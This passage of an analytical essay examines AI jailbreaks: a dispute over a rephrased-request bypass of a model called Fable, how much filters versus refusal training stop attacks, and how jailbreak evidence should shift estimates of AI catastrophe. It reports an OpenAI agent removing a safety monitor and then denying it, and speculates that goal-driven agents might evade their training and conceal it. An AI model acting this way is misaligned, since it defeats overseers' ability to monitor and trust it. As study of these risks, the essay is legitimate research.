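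Moussouris, the security specialist, denied that there had been a jailbreak. Anthropic had shown her the White House's report to get her opinion, and she said the company wasn't paying her. By her account, Fable refused to review code with known or deliberately planted flaws but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then turned the fixes into scripts for testing the patches, a process that took several manual steps. She called this "the model working as intended" for defensive work.

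Whether it was a jailbreak depends on what Anthropic had trained Fable to refuse. If Anthropic wanted Fable to refuse to look for security flaws, the researchers got around that refusal by rewording their request, which is a jailbreak by the usual definition, however little harm came of it. If Anthropic wanted Fable to refuse only help with attacks, the repair was always allowed and the first refusal was the mistake. Either way, Fable treated two requests about the same code differently because of their wording. That is evidence of brittleness, but it doesn't show that the model had become an easy tool for criminals.

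The two sides also applied different standards. Anthropic argued in its defence that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, while the government acted on a single narrow one. A news report that Willison discusses noted that perfect resistance might be impossible. It also quoted a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said the matter might ultimately depend on Anthropic's attitude.

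The ban was temporary. FAR.AI's leaderboard included Fable 5 by the end of July, and in November Anthropic announced successors to both models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic's filters had one of the best records in outside tests, so the pause suggests that models need stronger filters as they become more capable. A filter that experts can beat in a week may be good enough for a chatbot that offers little more than a library does, but far too weak for one that could stand in for a team of specialists. Even if filters take longer to break each year, the harm from each successful break can rise faster.

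### What the filters did and what the model did

A filter can make a chatbot much safer without changing the model behind it. To learn whether models' values have deepened, researchers therefore have to separate the filter's effect from the model's, which few published tests allow.

Sharma and colleagues tested a random sample of prompts from their contest on four set-ups. A model with no refusal training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts. Refusal training reduced this to about 14%. Adding a filter on the user's messages reduced it to 2%, and adding a filter on the model's answers reduced it to 0.5%.

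These figures understate the effect of refusal training because the attackers wrote their prompts to get past a model that already refused plain requests. They often did so by softening the question until even an unrestricted model revealed little. Refusal training is far more effective against ordinary users, but against these determined attackers, the filters provided nearly all the protection.

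In 2025, Willison used Anthropic's own documents to compare how well two Claude models resisted attackers' instructions hidden in material that the models read while operating a computer. Without extra safeguards, Claude Opus 4 resisted 71% of the attacks and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted 74%. With safeguards, the figures were 89% and 88%. The newer model was no harder to fool than the older one, and the safeguards helped both considerably.

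Davies's break times suggest that companies built defences subject by subject. Resistance rose most where companies had invested in it, and models came to take 30 times as long to break on biological misuse as on other harms. If training had given models a stronger general aversion to doing harm, they should have become harder to break on every kind of harmful request. Some of the investment may have gone into training the models, so the break times don't separate the effect of the filters from that of training.

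There is also evidence that models' own conduct has improved. Deliberative alignment helped OpenAI's o1 refuse more forbidden requests without refusing more harmless ones. The six OpenAI models from 2025 that Ye and colleagues tested also resisted standard jailbreaks far better than GPT-4 had in 2023. The tests differ, but the gap is too large to dismiss. However, forged reasoning still often worked on those models, and better resistance to familiar attacks doesn't show whether a model cares more about the harm.

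Anthropic's newest filter complicates the division, because its first stage is a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activity. In a stored set of about 7,000 attempts to get weapons information, only about 1.4% succeeded when the probe was the only safeguard. So the model's activity often showed that an exchange was harmful even when the model would have answered. Zhao, Huang and colleagues had found the same separation between recognising harm and refusing. Anthropic's probe in effect connects the two from outside by stopping the answer when the signal is strong, which makes the product safer without teaching the model anything new.

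### How the forecasts have done

Mowshowitz was right that models keep their abilities after safety training and that people keep finding ways to reach them. The UK institute's experts broke every system they tested. But "futility" was too strong, since a defence that takes a specialist a day to beat will stop most of the casual users who weren't deterred by ChatGPT's first refusals. The forecast holds up better as a narrower objection to "output tuning", which was Mowshowitz's target, because much of the improvement came from adding filters rather than from tuning.

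Alexander's prediction came closest. For the best closed models and the most heavily guarded subjects, security now looks much as it does for other software, with paid contests, professional testers and a stream of fixes. He had expected companies to reach this point by training away one failure after another, but he didn't foresee how uneven the result would be. In July 2026, for example, two companies' models still resisted a search that had broken a competitor's model for $58.

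Pope's claim holds up fairly well for OpenAI's later products. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that in FAR.AI's tests, GPT-5's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse were stronger than those of o3, an earlier model. But the claim was doubtful for the models he named, because Shen, Chen and colleagues had found that the average jailbreak worked equally often on GPT-4 and on the model behind the original ChatGPT.

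Pope also expected robustness to increase with scale. Across the models Davies compared, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, but the most effective attack researchers tried on each model got it to answer more than 99% of the forbidden requests they tested.

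## How far jailbreaks should move an estimate of AI catastrophe

People who worry about AI often ask one another for a "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. In 2023 some of them cited jailbreaks as a reason for concern, but hardly anyone seems to have said how much jailbreaks had changed their estimate.

### Worries and numbers in 2023

Mowshowitz saw "full futility" in OpenAI's approach but gave no probability of disaster in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came closer to connecting jailbreaks with disaster in July 2023. He called RLHF and a related method used by Anthropic "highly porous" (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He compared them with the safety systems of a nuclear plant and said they "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". He also cited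 an MIT experiment in which chatbots gave students advice about potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The experimenters blamed developers' heavy reliance on RLHF.

Russell also warned of human extinction, but he gave no probability and never used the word "jailbreak". His fear of extinction rested more on the goals a model might have than on refusals that could be bypassed. He thought a model trained to imitate people might pick up human goals, such as becoming rich and powerful, and that nobody could find out which goals it had. He treated the advice about pathogens separately, as a risk from existing systems.

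The part of Russell's testimony most like the argument from jailbreaks concerns the board game Go. His group had shown that an average player could beat supposedly superhuman Go programs by playing in an unusual but legal style. He suggested that such programs may only seem superhuman, because they can fail in situations unlike those in their training. In December, he told a Senate forum that removing the guardrails from open models was "trivially easy" (*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, 2023). He also called it an unacceptable risk to continue towards general-purpose AI with current levels of safety, again without giving a figure.

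Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave an estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe that summer, but not on the same occasion as he talked about jailbreaks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO says jailbreaking AI systems could become a matter of "life and death"*, he feared that within two or three years models would be able to do very dangerous things in science and biology, "and then a jailbreak could be life or death". The 10% figure in that article is his estimate of the chance that a shortage of good data would halt progress.

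At a conference on 10 July, Amodei said he expected things to go really well but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). He didn't mention jailbreaks as a reason for this estimate.

Testifying alongside Russell two weeks later, he separated medium-term risks, in which people misuse AI that is good at science, from long-term risks, in which autonomous models threaten humanity (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). The jailbreaks he had called a matter of life or death belong to the first group, but his estimate of 10% or 20% could cover both.

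Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that Amodei gave a higher figure in September 2025, a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". The two phrases may not mean the same thing, so his estimate may not have risen. If it did, jailbreaks probably don't explain the rise, because Anthropic had spent the two years in between making its products much harder to jailbreak.

### Whether OpenAI was surprised

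Jailbreaks are more alarming if OpenAI didn't expect them, because a company that misjudges the safety of a chatbot may also misjudge the safety of something much more dangerous. Yudkowsky argued in December 2022 that OpenAI probably hadn't expected them. He guessed that the company thought it was trying hard but had nobody on its team who was really creative about breaking things, let alone as creative as the whole internet.

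A researcher who had worked on the original RLHF method replied that this showed a poor understanding of the situation. The attacks were easy to find, and OpenAI had warned at launch that ChatGPT would sometimes respond to harmful instructions. Releasing it with weak safeguards also made sense, because people could find the forbidden information with a search engine and a visible failure would encourage other researchers to work on the problem.

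The same researcher was also pessimistic, believing that AI companies were on course to run a large risk of catastrophic misalignment. The researcher feared that if Yudkowsky was wrong about what companies knew, their staff would more easily dismiss his other warnings.

Yudkowsky said his impression came partly from ChatGPT denying abilities it turned out to have. He supposed the people who trained it to give those denials had believed them. The reply was that ChatGPT made many kinds of false statements about itself, including that it was incapable of giving false answers, which OpenAI obviously didn't believe. It had probably learned the form of such denials from a few accurate examples and then used it everywhere.

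Yudkowsky suggested a way to settle such arguments in future. Before a release, a company could write down its predictions in enough detail that finding far fewer weaknesses would count as a pleasant surprise. It could also publish hashes of its four best attacks. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and nobody can work out the text from it. If users then found the same attacks, the company could publish its original text, and anyone could check it against the hash to confirm the company had known about them.

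Without such a record, people had to guess. Anthropic's tests earlier that year could support either side, because its staff had found role-play jailbreaks but its paid testers had not.

The answer bears mainly on OpenAI's competence. How much jailbreaks should change someone's estimate of catastrophe depends on what that person had expected. Let H be a hypothesis and J the event that users jailbreak the chatbot. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of H after seeing J:

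P(H given J) = P(H) × P(J given H) / P(J)

Seeing jailbreaks (J) can multiply the probability of a hypothesis (H) by at most 1/P(J), because P(J given H) can't be more than 1. If you had been 95% sure that users would jailbreak ChatGPT, seeing them do it could raise any hypothesis you thought 50% likely to no more than about 53%, and if you had been certain, it couldn't change your estimate at all.

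Yudkowsky saw the jailbreaks as part of a predictable series of unpleasant surprises, so he could learn less from them than people who had confidently expected OpenAI's safeguards to hold. Those people should have learned, among other things, to take his forecasts more seriously.

### A worked example

Let H be the claim that preference training will not give stronger systems safe goals. Suppose, for illustration, that you think H is 50% likely, and that catastrophe is 30% likely if H is true and 2% likely if it is false. Your overall estimate of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2%, or 16%.

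Now users jailbreak the chatbot. If you think this was 95% likely given H and 80% likely otherwise, the probability of H rises to

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

and your estimate of catastrophe rises to about 17%. If you think jailbreaks were 90% likely given H but only 30% likely otherwise, H rises to 75% and catastrophe to 23%. The evidence is the same in both cases. It has more effect in the second because jailbreaks would have been surprising if H were false.

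The starting point matters too. The table gives the estimate of catastrophe for people who begin with different views of H.

| Probability of H at the start | Catastrophe, before jailbreaks | After, if 95% and 80% | After, if 90% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 16.0% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| 90% | 27.2% | 27.6% | 29.0% |

Even under the assumptions that give jailbreaks more weight, someone who was already 90% sure of H barely changes their estimate, while someone who doubted H nearly doubles theirs. The doubter's new estimate is still far below the believer's original one. People who start with different views about AI can therefore agree completely on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the danger.

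No column can exceed 30%, because that is the chance of catastrophe if H is certainly true. Anyone who wants a much higher figure has to argue that systems with unsafe goals would probably succeed in doing enormous damage. Jailbreaks that get a chatbot to explain how to start a stolen car are little evidence of that.

Most of the disagreement is about how likely jailbreaks would be if H were false. In 2022 they would probably still have been likely, because safety training was new and used few examples, a huge number of people could look for gaps, and even people with good values fall for tricks. Qi and colleagues later succeeded with a few hundred extra examples, which also suggests that developers could have fixed some of the early weakness.

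The best argument for a low figure, made in the 2026 post, is that refusing flagrant requests should have been the easiest rule to teach. This argument is stronger after years of effort than it was on ChatGPT's first day. But 30% still seems too low for a product that OpenAI had said would sometimes fail.

A second jailbreak should raise the probability of H much less than the first, and the thousandth screenshot of one should barely change it. On the second set of assumptions, each jailbreak is three times as likely if H is true. Applying that factor to ChatGPT and again to GPT-4 would raise the probability from 50% to 75% and then to 90%. The second increase is too large, because once users had jailbroken ChatGPT, most people expected them to jailbreak GPT-4 as well, whether or not they believed H.

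If nobody had been able to jailbreak ChatGPT, the same 95% and 80% figures imply that the probability of H would have fallen from 50% to 20%, and the probability of catastrophe from 16% to about 8%. That result would have changed the estimate more than the jailbreaks did because it was less expected.

The best closed models have since become harder to break, but this should lower the estimate of catastrophe much less than an unbreakable ChatGPT would have, because the improvement took years of work and much of it came from separate filters. Developers would probably have managed that whether or not H was true. In 2022, a researcher explaining ChatGPT's faults expected developers to make chatbots robust enough for practical purposes, and hoped that nobody would then conclude that much smarter models would be as easy to align.

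Another participant in that discussion gave a more worrying reason for caution: some failures might show up only when an AI is strong enough for a takeover to succeed. On that view, even a chatbot that always refused harmful requests would be little evidence that a stronger AI would be safe.

### Whether present models are evidence at all

The calculation works only if chatbots resemble the systems that might cause a catastrophe closely enough to be evidence about them. The 2023 post *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* denies that they do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.

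The post was a reply to optimists who had cited studies of existing models against the older, mostly theoretical arguments that AGI would be extremely hard to align. Its author accepted much of what they said about language models, but argued that if these models lack the dangerous properties that the theory attributes to AGI, this may show only that they aren't AGI and won't become it simply by growing. The author thought it extraordinary to assume that the field had already found the general recipe for intelligence.

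In the worked example, if this view is right, jailbreaks are equally likely whether H is true or false, so the probability of H stays at 50% and the probability of catastrophe stays at 16%.

This view is also a reason to discount good behaviour. Someone who dismisses a chatbot's patience and apparent decency because it isn't AGI can't consistently present its jailbreaks as a preview of AGI. Optimists may make the same mistake in reverse, accepting the decency as evidence and calling the jailbreaks a quirk of current technology.

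Commenters thought "nearly no data" was much too strong. One objected to the sharp line between AGI and everything else. Nobody knew in advance how strongly a system would have to pursue goals to be as useful as a language model. It might have had to be as wilful as a chimpanzee, which cooperates only when it benefits. Language models turned out to be far easier to direct than animals, so the evidence could have been more worrying than it was.

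Another commenter pointed to training in which a model judges its own answers against written principles. The pessimistic theory seemed to predict that this would go badly, but it had worked fairly well. If present models can judge their own plans sensibly, later ones may too, which would make them less likely to carry out terrible plans. Another reply was that somebody might build AGI out of language models coordinated by ordinary software, in which case the behaviour of those models would matter a great deal.

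One critic of the post, who agreed with it about casual observation, thought researchers could learn a lot about AGI from present models, but probably more from carefully designed experiments than from looking at ChatGPT's properties. That seems right for jailbreaks, since Betley and colleagues' comparison of a jailbroken model with one trained on insecure code revealed much more about harmful goals than another successful role-play prompt would have.

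Since 2023, language models have become harder to distinguish from the systems people fear. Developers now turn them into agents that work for long periods with little supervision, and some of OpenAI's agents have broken rules without any user asking them to. If dangerous systems develop from agents like these, present models provide relevant evidence, though more of it will come from how the agents behave than from jailbreaks.

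### Brittle systems and power-seeking ones

A 2026 essay on the "projection problem" accepted that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence, but criticised how researchers look for early signs of that threat. According to the essay, they take a fear about superintelligence, such as long-term deception, and test for it in a language model. They give the model conflicting objectives, and it reasons its way to one of them. If the result looks sinister, they report it as a warning about future AI.

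The author thought such results showed only that models can reason and that methods for aligning them are brittle. Language models will also write at length about spiritual oneness if the conversation leads there, yet nobody predicts from this that future AI will be spiritual. The essay distinguishes a misaligned AI, which pursues its own goals against our interests, from a failure to align, in which a trained system doesn't do what its developers wanted. A jailbreak would normally be a failure to align.

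On this account, current systems are dangerous because they are messy, not because they are powerful. The author worried that calling every failure a warning of takeover would make people less likely to listen when truly autonomous systems arrived. In a later comment, the author proposed asking whether a misaligned model could stay in use and acquire power. By that standard, another jailbreak or another test showing that alignment breaks under pressure adds very little when everyone already knows that models are brittle.

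This is a good reason not to add up jailbreaks as though each one brought a takeover closer. But the essay understates what current systems can do. It says that models can't stay consistent when someone slightly rewords a prompt, let alone carry out a long deception. OpenAI's agent removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. That wasn't a long deception either, but it happened without anyone placing the agent in an artificial dilemma.

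Brittle safety training can also matter if a system does seek power. One commenter in an earlier debate observed that ChatGPT wasn't trying to jailbreak itself. Another replied that an agent with a lasting goal might have a reason to. If its training rules out an effective way to reach the goal, the agent benefits from getting round the training, and a cleverer agent would be better at it. If developers fixed every case they noticed, they might favour agents that got round their training and hid it.

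That is speculation, and it assumes that a lasting goal exists, which is disputed. But an agent with such a goal might be able to use the same gaps in its training that jailbreaks reveal.

### Catastrophe through misuse

If the argument that jailbreaks are misuse succeeds, it lowers only the part of the estimate that covers catastrophes started by an AI. A catastrophe caused by someone who tricked an AI into helping would kill just as many people.

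Suppose, again with invented numbers, that you put the chance of catastrophe through misalignment at 10% and through misuse at 2%. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98, or 11.8%. You then read Pope's essay and decide that jailbreaks show how readily AI obeys people, so you lower misalignment to 9%. But the same obedience would help a terrorist, so you raise misuse to 5%. The total rises to 1 − 0.91 × 0.95, or about 13.6%, even though you accepted the reassuring interpretation of jailbreaks.

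If you had raised misuse only to 2.5%, the total would have fallen to about 11.3%. So whether the total rises or falls depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what a malicious person could already do. In 2022 it added little, because most of what ChatGPT revealed was already easy to find. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Amodei said some steps in making biological weapons required knowledge that couldn't be found through Google or in textbooks. A jailbroken model that could supply that knowledge would add much more. This is why he expected jailbreaks to become a matter of life or death, even though he thought Anthropic was getting better at preventing them.

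Open-weight models limit how much a jailbreak adds to the risk of misuse. If a criminal can download a model that is nearly as capable and doesn't refuse requests, jailbreaking a closed one gives them only a small advantage. The risk may still be high, but it comes from the capability being available at all. Jailbreaks matter most when the closed model can do something dangerous that no open one can.

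Some people doubt that misuse deserves much weight in an estimate of extinction risk. One commenter argued that human misuse could kill everyone only if AI was already very powerful, and that by then AI acting on its own would be just as serious a concern. If alignment is hard, preventing misuse won't be enough to prevent catastrophe, but if alignment is easy, misuse becomes the main remaining danger. In the worked example, the 2% chance of catastrophe when H is false has to include catastrophes from misuse. Someone who thinks obedient AI would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands should start with a figure higher than 2%.

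Misuse and misalignment can also combine. Russell warned in his July testimony that malicious people might deliberately deploy highly capable but unsafe AI for their own ends, and that this could lead to a global loss of human control. Such a disaster would start as misuse, but nobody would be able to stop it. Anyone who estimated the two risks as if they were independent would put it in the wrong category or miss it.
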